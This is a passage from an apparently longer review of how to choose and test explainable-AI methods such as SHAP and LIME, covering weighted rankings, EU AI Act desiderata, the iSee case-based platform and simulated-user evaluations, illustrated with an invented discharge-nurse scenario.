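Cⱼ = σⱼ × Σₖ (1 − rⱼₖ), and wⱼ = Cⱼ / Σₖ Cₖ

Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of the scores on criterion j, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, and rⱼₖ is the correlation between criteria j and k. A criterion gets a high weight if the methods differ on it and it doesn't repeat what other criteria measure.

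Matejová and Paralič call these weights objective, which is true only in the sense that nobody chose them. For methods A and B, CRITIC gives 0.25 to faithfulness, 0.25 to stability and 0.5 to comprehensibility, so B scores higher, at 0.725 to A's 0.625. Comprehensibility gets half the weight because it ranks the two methods in the opposite order from the other criteria, not because the nurse has little time.

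The tool then ranks the candidates with ten formulas, including the weighted sum. TOPSIS measures each candidate's distance d⁺ from an imaginary best candidate and d⁻ from an imaginary worst one, and ranks by d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻). VIKOR also penalises a candidate for its single worst criterion, and PROMETHEE II compares candidates in pairs. The tool combines the ten rankings with a Borda count, in which the first of n candidates gets n − 1 points, the second n − 2, and the last none. All ten formulas use the same scores and weights, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of the result.

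The last step is a sensitivity analysis. The tool adds the same number δ to every weight and rescales the results to add up to 1:

w′ⱼ = wⱼ + δ, and w″ⱼ = w′ⱼ / Σₖ w′ₖ

It does this for 20 values of δ between −0.4 and +0.4. With ten formulas, that makes 200 rankings.

This test is weaker than it looks, because adding the same positive δ to every weight makes the weights more equal without changing which criterion matters most. Some negative values of δ do change the order, and the published tables appear to use the absolute value of any weight that falls below zero. When the test starts from the auditor's weights, method A ranks first in the weighted sum at every value of δ in the range. By this test, A's lead would be completely robust, although the nurse's weights reverse it. Rerunning the ranking with each stakeholder's weights would be more useful.

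### The published rankings

Matejová and Paralič demonstrate the tool on three cases, which include some methods not yet described here. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that influenced a neural network, Kernel SHAP works on any model, and Tree SHAP is a version for models built from decision trees. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are feature-attribution methods for neural networks.

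| Case | Source of the scores | Weights | Borda points | Most first places in the sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful images | Survey of 70 people | Pairwise | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME, 98.5% |
| Diabetes risk | 11 metrics from a benchmark | CRITIC | Tree SHAP 19, Kernel SHAP 6, LIME 5 | Tree SHAP, 94.3% |
| Credit | 23 metrics from a benchmark | CRITIC | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, Integrated Gradients 2 | LIME, 81.5% |

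In the first case, the model looks for hate speech in images. The respondents, aged 18 to 22, saw explanations from all three methods and rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 7. An imagined team of researchers then set the weights.

| Criterion | Weight | LIME | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.476 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.49 |
| Understandability | 0.234 | 5.46 | 5.46 | 4.83 |
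| Usefulness | 0.151 | 5.41 | 5.39 | 4.76 |
| Satisfaction | 0.088 | 5.47 | 5.60 | 4.81 |
| Informativeness | 0.053 | 5.33 | 5.23 | 4.80 |

LIME ranked first under all ten formulas and stayed first in 98.5% of the sensitivity tests, but the survey results for LIME and SHAP are effectively tied. LIME's weighted average is only about 0.006 points higher on a seven-point scale. If each figure is the mean of 70 answers, one person rating SHAP's trustworthiness one point higher would put SHAP ahead in the weighted sum. Grad-CAM's last place is more believable, since it trails by about half a point.

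The sensitivity analysis can't show this because it changes the weights but keeps the averages the same. The researchers could check how much the result depends on who happened to answer by drawing new samples of 70 from the existing answers, with repetition, and rerunning the ranking on each. Even that wouldn't show whether content moderators, who would use the explanations in this scenario, agree with the respondents. "Trustworthiness" here means that the explanation increased people's confidence in the model's decision, which is good only if the decision was right.

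In the diabetes case, an imagined doctor wants to understand a model's risk predictions and finds scores for the three methods in a study of a similar problem. She uses CRITIC to set the weights. The largest weight, 0.227, goes to representativeness, on which LIME scored 11 and the other two 10. Rescaling stretches that small gap to the full range from 0 to 1. Fidelity gets 0.083, the lowest weight above zero, although Tree SHAP scored 2 on it and the others 0.7 and 0.6. Three criteria, including how well the methods express uncertainty, get no weight because all the methods scored the same. This makes sense for ranking, but it could hide a failure that all the methods share, because a ranking puts one method first even when none is good enough.

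Tree SHAP is still a reasonable choice, because it matches or beats Kernel SHAP on all 11 criteria and beats LIME on most of the criteria where the two differ. The doctor could have seen this without weighting the criteria. But she plans to use Tree SHAP to explain the prognosis to patients, and none of the scores measured whether patients understand its explanations.

The credit case is the most troubling, because SHAP wins with the original weights but LIME comes first in 81.5% of the sensitivity tests. Matejová and Paralič conclude that LIME is the more dependable choice. In their tables, however, adding 0.4 to each of the 23 weights makes them almost equal, between 0.042 and 0.050, and most of the other steps have a similar effect. The 81.5% therefore mostly reflects LIME winning when every criterion counts about equally. At the two smallest changes, where δ is about −0.02 and +0.02,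 SHAP comes first in 18 of 20 rankings. A team that trusted its original weights would have good reason to keep SHAP.

Equal weights aren't neutral either. Of the 23 criteria, 16 are survey questions, so equal weighting gives people's opinions 70% of the weight, compared with 57% under CRITIC. Over-reliance and under-reliance, the two criteria closest to appropriate reliance, together get 9% under equal weights. Adding ten more survey questions would probably shrink that share further, even if nobody had decided that reliance mattered less.

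### Six desiderata from the EU AI Act

Requirements can also come from law. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets out a right to explanation. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) describes this right as applying to systems the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as education, employment and access to essential services. Critical infrastructure is exempt. Health care isn't a separate area on the paper's list, so the invented hospital would first have to find out whether the right covers its model. Legal scholars also disagree about whether the Act requires explanation methods.

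*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems have since moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital should check whether the right to explanation applies from the same dates.

Krutský and colleagues condense 17 properties from earlier research into six desiderata. A flowchart links them to the kind of application and the purpose of the explanation.

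| Desideratum | Meaning | Applications that call for it | Purposes that call for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation matches the model's behaviour | All | All |
| Robustness | Small changes to the input don't upset it | Safety-critical systems | Checking a decision against expertise |
| Intuitiveness | Lay people can understand it | Surveillance and control | Learning how to change a decision |
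| Verifiability | Experts can compare it with what they know | Safety-critical systems, access to rights or resources | Checking against expertise, checking compliance |
| Actionability | It suggests how to change the model or its output | Access to rights or resources, influence on behaviour | Changing a decision, improving the model |
| Scalability | It is practical to compute for large models | None in particular | Checking compliance, improving the model |

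The worked example is a system that watches students through a camera for signs of cheating. As a surveillance system, it requires intuitiveness, along with faithfulness, which every use case requires. A school that wants to check the system against its own experience of cheating also needs robustness and verifiability. If the model is already a neural network that takes images directly, the school may be limited to heat maps that highlight parts of the picture. If the developers can still change the model, they could have it extract facial features first and then offer counterfactuals based on those features. The example is useful because the requirements are set early enough to influence the model.

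In the invented hospital, home visits are a resource, so the flowchart points to verifiability and actionability. It adds intuitiveness because the patient wants to change the decision. If the nurse wants to check the score against her experience, she also needs robustness. With five of the six required, the choice isn't much narrower.

The team is then supposed to pick the method that meets the most desiderata within its technical limits. This amounts to a weighted sum with equal weights and yes-or-no scores. Krutský and colleagues treat an unfaithful explanation as useless or harmful, so requiring every candidate method to be faithful would fit their argument better. Their definition of actionability is also too narrow for the nurse, because it concerns the score and not the patient's health. They illustrate the framework but don't test it on users.

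### Automated recommenders

Other tools are meant to make more of the choice for the user. AutoXAI, which Cugny and colleagues published in 2022, selects a method based on the data, the model and the user's needs, then tunes the method's settings to improve chosen metrics. Matejová and Paralič point out that it covers only three methods. In eXplego, the user answers two to five questions in a decision tree that leads to one of 13 methods for tabular data.

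Breuer and Albayrak argue in *Towards Automated Human-Centered Recommendation of Explainable AI Solutions* that most recommenders focus on the technical side and neglect the people who will read the explanation. The user of their tool describes in ordinary language what the readers know about machine learning and about their own field, which questions they have, and what they want to achieve. A customised version of GPT-4 combines this description with a database of methods and a file of design principles. It then recommends a method and ways to present it, such as adding text to a chart or showing only the most important inputs.

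Breuer and Albayrak first tried structured databases, but kept finding new combinations of model and audience that didn't fit. Free text handles such combinations better. A nurse can write that she has one minute and doesn't know what log-odds are, without turning that into a weight. But nobody can inspect how a language model weighs the requirements. With a table, the auditor can see that 0.425 is the turning point, whereas a language model could change its recommendation after a small change in wording, and the user wouldn't know why. Breuer and Albayrak admit that using an unexplainable model for this job is somewhat contradictory.

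Breuer and Albayrak tested the tool on two invented cases. Its recommendations for a senior cancer doctor included medical vocabulary and counterfactual explanations. For engineers working on a model of extreme weather, it recommended technical language, feature attribution and a way to try out scenarios. They judged both sets of recommendations suitable. They also used two automatic measures of how closely the design advice matched their own principles in meaning. The first, on a scale from −1 to 1, gave 0.555 for the doctor and 0.675 for the engineers. The second, a language model's rating out of 5, gave 4.38 and 4.625.

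The principles were in the file the tool received, so these figures show that it follows its instructions, but not that the principles are right for cancer doctors or that any doctor would understand the result. A newer language model might well give better advice, but this evaluation couldn't detect the improvement.

### Evidence that rankings help

None of these works compares people who used a ranking or recommender with people who chose in some other way. The survey of 70 people comes closest to user evidence, but they rated explanations, not the tool, and nobody measured any decisions. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) proposes another mapping from users, goals and data to methods. It cites one review in which fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual explanations included tests with users, and another in which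 fewer than 5% of papers did. A team that wants to score comprehensibility will therefore find no published figure for many methods.

Borrowing a figure from another use case is also risky. Hashemi and colleagues describe a study of credit scoring in Sweden in which users trusted SHAP more than LIME and found SHAP the most useful of three prototypes. In the survey about hateful images, the two methods were nearly equal. The model, the type of data and the people all differed, so neither result is a good guide to what a discharge nurse would prefer.

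A direct test of the ranking tool would be fairly simple. Several teams would work with the same model, nurses and list of methods, and half of the teams would also get the tool. Researchers would compare how well the nurses decide with the explanations each team picked. If both groups of teams mostly chose SHAP, the tool would have made no difference to the nurses, however carefully the teams had weighted their requirements.

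## Can an explanation strategy that worked before be reused?

A team can avoid scoring every method by copying what worked for a similar model and similar people. Case-based reasoning software does this by storing past problems with their solutions, finding the ones most like a new problem, and adapting a solution to fit. The iSee platform, from a European research project, applies this to explanation strategies, which are one or more explanation methods with rules for when to show each. A strategy with several methods suits a nurse who looks at an attribution chart and then wants to see something else. However, iSee records whether people liked a strategy, not whether they made good decisions with it.

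### Describing a use case and finding a match

*iSee* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) defines a case as c = {D, S, O}. The description D covers the model, its users and what they need to know. The solution S is the explanation strategy, and the outcome O is the users' feedback. A new use case has only a description, which a "design user", someone who knows both the model and the people it serves, provides through a web form. The form's options come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary, so that different teams use the same terms.

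Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *CBR driven Interactive Explainable AI*, list 13 attributes for comparing a new use case with a stored one.

| Attributes | Entry for the invented nurse | Similarity, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI task, AI method | Binary classification, logistic regression | Closeness in a hierarchy of terms |
| Type of data | Table | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |
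| Five properties of the explanation, such as its scope | One patient at a time, and so on | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |
| Intent | Transparency | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |
| Knowledge of AI, knowledge of the field | None, expert | 1 if identical, otherwise 0 |
| Technical facilities | Touch screen, mouse | Share of her items that the stored case also has |
| Questions | Why is she at 45%? Which inputs does the model use? How much does living alone matter? | Share of her questions that the stored case also has |

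The overall similarity between a query q and a case c is the plain average:

sim(q, c) = (1/13) × Σⱼ sⱼ(q, c)

where sⱼ is the similarity on attribute j. The 2024 version first drops every case with a different type of data.

Suppose one stored case comes from a bank. Its loan officers know lending but not AI, and their model is a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The case matches the nurse's on 11 attributes, gets 0.5 for the AI method, and covers two of her three questions, so its similarity is (11 + 0.5 + 0.67) / 13 = 0.94. A second case comes from another hospital with the same kind of readmission model and the same three questions. Its nurses are rated as AI novices rather than as having no AI knowledge, and they have a touch screen but no mouse. That case gets (11 + 0.5) / 13 = 0.88, so the bank's strategy ranks first.

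This happens because a mouse can carry more weight than one of the nurse's questions, and because none of the 13 attributes records the field of application or the decision the person has to make. The software allows weights, but Wijekoon and colleagues had not set any in 2023. The case base was also small. It started with 12 cases from a review of 50 papers, and each case had a single explanation method. The closest of 12 cases may still be a poor match. By 2024 the case base also had several cases from industry.

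### How a behaviour tree picks the next explanation

iSee stores each strategy as a behaviour tree, a kind of diagram that programmers use to control robots and video-game characters. It branches downwards from a single root. The nodes at the ends of the branches do something, such as showing a chart or asking a question, and each ends in success or failure. The nodes above them use these results to determine what runs next.

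- A sequence node runs its children from left to right and stops at the first failure. It succeeds only if all of them succeed, like a checklist.
- A fallback node, which iSee calls a priority node, runs its children from left to right and stops at the first success. It fails only if all of them fail.
- A condition node checks whether something is true. At the start of a sequence, it can keep the remaining steps from running.

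A tree for the nurse's first question could look like this:

- Sequence
  - Condition: did the nurse ask why the risk is high?
  - Fallback
    - Sequence: show the attribution, then ask whether it answers her question
    - Sequence: show similar patients, then ask again
    - Sequence: show a counterfactual, then ask again

The nurse first sees the attribution, in which living alone gets 0.8. If she answers no, the first inner sequence fails and the fallback node moves on to similar patients. The hospital doesn't let her see other patients' records, so this step shows only that 9 of the 20 most similar patients came back. If she answers yes, the fallback node succeeds and the tree stops. If she answers no again, she sees that the model's prediction for her patient would be 27% if the patient lived with someone.

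The tree stops at the first explanation that satisfies the nurse, even if she has misunderstood it. If she reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of readmission and is satisfied, she will never reach the similar patients. Seeing that 9 out of 20 of them were readmitted might have corrected her misreading. A designer could replace "Does this answer your question?" with a question that checks her understanding, such as "What is this patient's risk?"

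Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, prefer these trees to diagrams of every permitted move between conversation states. A designer can replace one branch without redrawing the others, although running a tree takes more computation. The whole iSee conversation is also a tree, in which a chatbot greets the user, asks about their knowledge, confirms which prediction to explain, runs the strategy, and ends with a questionnaire.

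### Adapting a strategy and storing it again

The best-matching case may not cover all of a user's questions, so iSee can combine branches from several cases. *Failure-Driven Transformational Case Reuse of Explanation Strategies in CloodCBR* (Nkisi-Orji, Palihawadana and colleagues, 2023) uses the Gale-Shapley algorithm to pair new questions with stored ones, based on how similar a language model rates their wording. If two new questions match the same stored question, the algorithm pairs it with the closer one. The pairing is stable when no new question and stored question are both more similar to each other than to their current partners.

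Suppose the bank's case has only two questions, which match two of the nurse's three questions with similarities of 0.8 and 0.7. Her third question has no match and scores 0, so the average is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If the team requires at least 0.6, the program adds the questions from the next most similar case and repeats the matching. If one of those questions matches her third with a similarity of 0.9, the average rises to 0.8 and the program stops. The new strategy consists of the branches attached to the three matched questions.

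The design user can then edit the tree. *Building Personalised XAI Experiences Through iSee* (Caro-Martínez, Liret and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of 70 explanation programs and an editor that suggests a replacement when a program doesn't work with the user's model. People from the intended audience try the strategy in the chatbot and fill in the questionnaire. If the results are good, the design user can save the case for others to reuse; otherwise, they revise the strategy.

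Nkisi-Orji and colleagues tested the matching without human participants. They generated case bases of 20 to 100 cases by drawing questions at random from a list grouped by intent, then ran 50 generated queries. The score was the share of a query's questions that the program matched to a case with the same intent. Combining several cases scored higher than copying the nearest one. But "How to get a different outcome?" and "How can I change feature {feature} to get the same outcome?" have the same intent on the list, so matching one to the other would count as a full success. Nkisi-Orji and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not be enough to measure quality and propose a study with real cases and users.

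### Do similar use cases need similar explanations?

Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. The best evidence on whether this holds for explanations comes from another part of the iSee project. Darias, Caro-Martínez and colleagues (2022), in *Using Case-based Reasoning for Capturing Expert Knowledge on Explanation Methods*, asked 30 people to rate explanations from 1 to 7 in ten use cases, including cervical cancer prediction, apartment prices and fraud detection. Each rating became a case, which gave them 746. Some of the average ratings for data in tables were:

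| Method | Scope | Social | Economics | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable importance | Global | 5.89 | 5.59 | 5.34 | 4.80 |
| Accumulated local effects | Global | 6.07 | 5.59 | 4.82 | 3.20 |
| LIME | Local | 5.25 | 3.59 | 4.89 | 3.40 |
| Anchors | Local | – | 5.07 | 4.56 | 3.60 |

For global explanations, the field hardly matters. Variable importance was rated at most 0.18 points below the best method in any of these fields, so a team could use it every time without needing a case base. The field matters more for local explanations. LIME was rated highest in medicine but 1.48 points below Anchors in economics, so a hospital that copied an economics case would probably pick a method rated lower in medicine.

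The low ratings in security may have little to do with the field itself. Darias and colleagues had only one security model, and for privacy reasons the participants did not know what its inputs meant. A plot of how the prediction changes with an unnamed input isn't much use. The ratings probably depended on whether the inputs had meaningful names, which the case descriptions did not record. A stored case can therefore look similar to a new one on every recorded attribute but differ in this respect.

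Darias and colleagues also tested whether their system could predict ratings. They held back 15% of the cases, predicted each rating from similar cases, and were off by 1.03 points on average. They don't give the error of a simpler guess, such as each method's average rating. The remaining 85% would usually have included other people's ratings of the same explanation in the same use case, so the test mainly shows that people who see the same explanation give it similar ratings. To test the assumption, they would have to hold back a whole use case, such as depression screening, and predict its ratings from the other nine.

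*Case-based Selection of Explanation Methods for Neural Network Image Classifiers* (Parejas-Llanovarced, Caro-Martínez and colleagues, 2023) also uses people's views of explanation quality to choose methods, but for image classifiers.

### Radiographs and six designers

iSee's main demonstration uses a neural network that looks for fractures in radiographs. A design user entered two groups, clinicians and managers, and asked for strategies to make the model transparent to clinicians. iSee returned three, and the design user picked the second. A clinician who asks about a prediction first sees an Integrated Gradients explanation, which shows how much different parts of the image contributed. If the clinician wants to verify it, the chatbot shows the most similar radiographs. If the clinician asks about performance, it shows the model's test results. Wijekoon and colleagues present this to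 illustrate the tools and didn't measure whether clinicians found more fractures.

Six design users tested the web form, three from industry and three from universities, all recruited through existing contacts. Each entered their own use case while thinking aloud, which took 26 minutes on average, and then answered 26 questions about the experience. Compared with a benchmark of 163 other products, the form rated "good" for novelty and how motivating it was. It was above average for attractiveness, clarity and efficiency, and below average for dependability, partly because users worried about security. All six needed prompting, and several did not realise that iSee had retrieved a strategy for each intent.

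Wijekoon and colleagues conclude that the platform is useful to both experts and non-experts. Their study suggests that designers can enter a use case in under half an hour with some help, which is not much time if the result is good. But nobody compared the retrieved strategies with ones the designers would have chosen themselves, and no clinicians or other end users took part.

### Follow-up explanations in conversation

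People often want a second explanation because of something in the first. In *Tell me more*, Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024) built the Intent Fulfilment Framework for these cases. It has five intents: understanding how the system works (transparency), judging how well it performs (effectiveness), finding out what to do about an output (actionability), checking it against rules (compliance), and looking for defects (debugging). Each intent has a list of questions, and each question has one recommended type of explanation. Other types can follow it in three ways.

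| Follow-up | Purpose | Example for the invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | Adds to the first explanation | A note that 0.8 is in log-odds and doesn't mean 80% |
| Replacement | Offers a substitute, often with contrasting information | Similar past patients instead of attributions |
| Validation | Checks the first explanation | A LIME explanation after a SHAP one |

Using one explanation method to validate another can mislead people. SHAP and LIME rank this patient's inputs differently, although both are right, so a nurse who compared them would see an apparent contradiction.

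The user study had 54 online participants, who played loan applicants and questioned a chatbot about the decision. One group of 25 got only the recommended explanations. The other 29 could also ask for follow-ups, and always got added text explaining the output. The second group gave more positive answers on a satisfaction questionnaire and fewer neutral or negative ones. They spent 18 minutes on average, compared with 13 in the first group. Wijekoon and colleagues interpret the extra time spent on explanations as a sign of engagement, but it would be a drawback for a nurse who has only one minute.

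The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that follow-ups were the cause. People in the first group complained that the explanations were too technical and asked for more text, which the second group got automatically. A third group with the text but no follow-ups would have separated the two effects. The paper also compares raw counts of answers without a statistical test. The second group had four more people, which could explain some of the extra positive answers but not the drop in negative ones.

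The study didn't test what participants had understood, so it can't show whether one participant in the second group was right that the detail would give applicants "an unbiased understanding" of the decision. Participants also didn't have to decide anything, such as whether to apply again or which detail of the application to change.

### What satisfaction scores leave out

A sample conversation from the 2022 paper shows how a questionnaire can miss a user's disagreement with the model. A clinician asks for similar radiographs that the model also marked as fractures. The chatbot shows two, then the areas that influenced the prediction. The clinician disagrees, pointing out a hairline fracture that the model missed. The chatbot replies that the model is right 83% of the time and that the comment will help to improve it. The final questionnaire covers only whether the explanations had enough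 detail and whether they conveyed the system's reliability and trustworthiness. The clinician agrees that they had enough detail and is neutral on the other two points.

The 2024 version of iSee stores the outcome as average scores on four aspects of the experience: learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement. Another hospital that retrieved the radiograph case would find these averages, which don't record the missed fracture.

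The rule for passing a strategy can also be lenient. For a loan system, Wijekoon and colleagues propose three questions and require positive responses to two of them. One is whether the experience helps applicants judge when to trust the system, and a strategy could pass even if every applicant answered no to that one.

Suppose the invented hospital tries two strategies on nurses who must choose which of two patients to visit. The first gets 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, and the nurses pick the patient who would benefit more in 50 of 100 choices, the same as chance. The second adds a warning that the score doesn't show whether visits help. It gets 3.5 for satisfaction, but the nurses choose correctly 60 times. If the hospital judged the strategies by satisfaction, it would probably save the first and revise the second. Other hospitals would then copy the first, and each satisfied group of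 nurses would make it look better established. The lower rating for the second strategy is plausible, because extra information reduced acceptance in Langer and colleagues' study of personnel selection.

iSee's structure could hold better evidence, because O can contain more than questionnaire scores. For radiographs, it could record whether clinicians reached the diagnosis that later tests confirmed, with and without the explanation. For home visits this is harder, since nobody knows whether a visited patient would have come back without the visit.

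### Language models that choose explanations

Some newer proposals let an AI agent, a language model that can run programs, choose the explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an agent that computes explanations such as feature importance on request and uses the conversation history to adapt to the user. If a nurse asked a question that no designer had anticipated, the agent could write code to answer it. According to the paper, evaluating how well agents personalise their responses is an open problem.

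Other systems use language models mainly to put explanations into words. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes several, including MAINLE, which divides the work among four agents. It notes that most agent systems in this area focus on conversation and typically try only one language model. Researchers evaluate the narratives with automatic measures, user surveys, or a second language model that grades them against a rubric. A readable account of SHAP values could get a high grade even if SHAP was the wrong method for the nurse.

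*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that analyse data, finds that their explanations are still limited and that post-hoc methods are often unfaithful. One benchmark it covers, InsightBench, scores agents on how well they communicate actionable business insights, but the survey found none that assesses explanations across a whole data-science project.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by using a language model only to recognise the nurse's question, and a behaviour tree to control which explanations follow. Staff could then read the whole tree before anyone used it, which isn't possible when an agent picks each explanation on the spot.

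## Can a method be tested on the use case before it is adopted?

A team can test an explanation method before adopting it, but the tests that are easiest to run provide the least information about the final decision. The hypothetical hospital could check whether explanations match its model, train an algorithm to stand in for the nurse, or watch real nurses decide with and without the explanations. The results of these tests can conflict. In one experiment on payment fraud, professional analysts were more confident in their decisions when they saw explanations, but they took longer and their performance did not measurably improve.

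### Explanation methods as diagnostics

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics*, compare explanation methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither lets a doctor "understand" a patient's health as a whole. Similarly, a method might detect one kind of error in a model without showing that the model deserves trust. They object that researchers design methods to meet narrow technical goals and then claim broad benefits, such as better debugging. They regard a method as only a potential diagnostic until someone has tested it on a well-defined task.

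The taxonomy has methods at one end and use cases at the other. The methods fall into four families, each with a local and a global version.

| Family | Question it answers | What the team has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much does each input affect the prediction? | The meaning of "importance" and the starting point |
| Counterfactual | Which low-cost change would give the desired prediction? | How to measure cost |
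| Approximation | Which simple model behaves like this one in a given region? | The region and the type of simple model |
| Sample importance | Which training cases influenced the prediction? | Varies from method to method |

The last column matters because two methods from the same family can answer different questions. For example, two SHAP explanations answer different questions if they use different reference patients. Interpretable models are not listed as a separate family because they are another way to answer the same questions.

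The use-case end starts with broad goals, such as debugging, trust and scientific discovery, which researchers and users are supposed to divide into target use cases narrow enough to test. Chen, Li and colleagues draw a cloud between the two ends because few studies had established which methods work for which tasks. They propose a three-step workflow for filling this gap and illustrate it with an imaginary data scientist who wants to debug a model that recognises objects in photographs.

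The first step is *problem definition*. "Debugging" is too vague to test, so the data scientist and the researchers discuss what kind of bug she fears. She suspects that the model predicts a tennis racket whenever a photograph contains a person, because the two often appear together in the training photographs. They narrow the use case to detecting whether a model relies on an object that usually appears with the target object. They leave out objects that rarely appear with the target, since reliance on them is harder to detect and probably needs a different test.

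In the second step, *method selection*, the team first checks that simpler tools can't do the job, then looks for a suitable family of methods. It rejects approximation because a small change in pixel values has no clear meaning in a photograph. It picks a counterfactual method, which finds the patches of the image that must change for the model's prediction to switch from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket" and displays them as a heat map. For comparison, it also tests Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps directly.

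Showing a counterfactual as a heat map uses the output of one family of explanation methods to answer a question meant for another. Chen, Li and colleagues warn that people often do this without checking whether the answer still holds. The nurse would be doing the same if she read the SHAP value of 0.4 for medicines as the effect of stopping one medicine, when that effect is only 0.1.

The third step is *method evaluation*. The team checks that each heat map is faithful, then builds some datasets in which rackets and players always appear together and others in which they don't, so that it knows which models have learned the bad habit. Next, the team measures how strongly each heat map highlights the player and checks whether this separates the bad models from the good ones. Finally, data scientists use the heat maps to pick out the bad models, and the team counts how often they are right.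 If the faithfulness scores predict these results, the next team can use such scores to rule out weak methods before paying for a user study.

The example is hypothetical, so there are no results to report. It is also a favourable case for testing, because the team can plant the error and so knows the right answer. The hospital can't create a test with a known answer for the nurse's question about which patient would gain more from a visit.

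### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic their task is. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) summarises these levels.

| Level | Who does what | Example for the invented hospital | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people take part | Change the inputs that SHAP ranks highest and see whether the score moves most | The explanation matches the model |
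| Human-grounded | People do a simplified task | Volunteers use the explanation to guess the model's score | People can extract information from it |
| Application-grounded | Real users do their real task | Discharge nurses choose who gets a visit, with and without the explanation | It helps nurses choose, provided the hospital can tell good choices from bad |

A functionally grounded test can rule out unfaithful methods, but several methods may pass, and the one that scores best may still be useless for allocating visits.

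Tests on simplified tasks involve people but can favour the wrong method. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues object to the popular task of guessing a model's output, because hardly anyone has to do this at work. They cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which neither success at guessing nor people's own ratings of the explanations predicted whether the explanations helped with a real task.

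Even a realistic study can't show whether explanations help unless it compares the model with explanations to the same model without them. In one study that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, anaesthetists worked either unaided or with a model and its SHAP explanations, so any improvement could have come from the model alone. The hospital would therefore need a group of nurses who see the score without an explanation.

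### Simulated users

Studies with people are expensive, so most compare only a few methods, often chosen because they are well known. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposes screening methods first with simulations called SimEvals, in which a machine-learning model, the "agent", takes the participant's place.

The researchers first choose a dataset, a type of model to explain and a rule that gives the correct answer to each question. They generate many examples, each containing exactly what a participant would see, such as one case and its SHAP values. They train a separate agent for each explanation method to predict the correct answers, and test it on new examples. If an agent still can't predict the answers after plenty of training, the explanation may not contain the information needed.

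In one of their tasks, participants see a piece of furniture's height, length and price, along with an importance score for each measurement, and say whether making the item longer would raise the price that a model predicts. The researchers trained 10,000 pricing models on artificial data, one for each example, so that the agent couldn't memorise how a single model behaves. They recruited 80 people online and assigned 20 to each type of information. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it.

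Another 80 people had to tell from charts whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. For a third task, guessing the model's output, the human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. In the table below, GAM stands for generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

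| Task | Information | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy (95% interval where newly measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Would a longer item cost more? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% (± 12.4) |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% (± 6.1) |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% (± 7.2) |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% (± 5.6) |
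| Is there a data error? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (± 11.5) |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% (± 7.2) |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (± 5.4) |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% (± 5.2) |

In all three tasks, the agents identified the methods that helped people most. A general ranking of methods is risky, though, because LIME was clearly best for the furniture question but of little use for finding the data error.

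The furniture result makes sense, because the question is about a slope, which LIME estimates and SHAP doesn't. Suppose the predicted price peaks at a length of 120 cm. A table 125 cm long is near the peak, so its length adds to the predicted price compared with the average table and has a positive SHAP value, but making the table longer would lower the price. Someone who read the positive value as "longer costs more" would expect the price to rise instead.

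The agent's accuracy doesn't predict human accuracy. In the data-error task, agents scored 100% with both SHAP and GAM, while people were right about two thirds of the time. Small differences between agents don't carry over to people either. In the furniture task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than without an explanation, whereas people did worse, though not by a statistically significant amount. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to act only on large differences between agents.

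People also worked under unusually easy conditions. In pilot studies, they struggled with items that had three or more measurements, so the researchers cut the number to two. The researchers also shortened the definition of "importance score" because a longer one led several participants to follow a strategy they believed the instructions had given them. An agent has neither problem, so its results could be much too optimistic for a nurse facing thirty inputs and an ambiguous label.

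An agent can also score poorly with a good explanation method if it needs more training examples than it was given. When Chen and colleagues used a different type of agent for the furniture task, it scored 48% with LIME after 16 training examples and 99.6% after 64. A team that stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the best method. The simulation also doesn't check whether explanations are faithful to the model, so an explanation could reveal the right answer while misdescribing the model.

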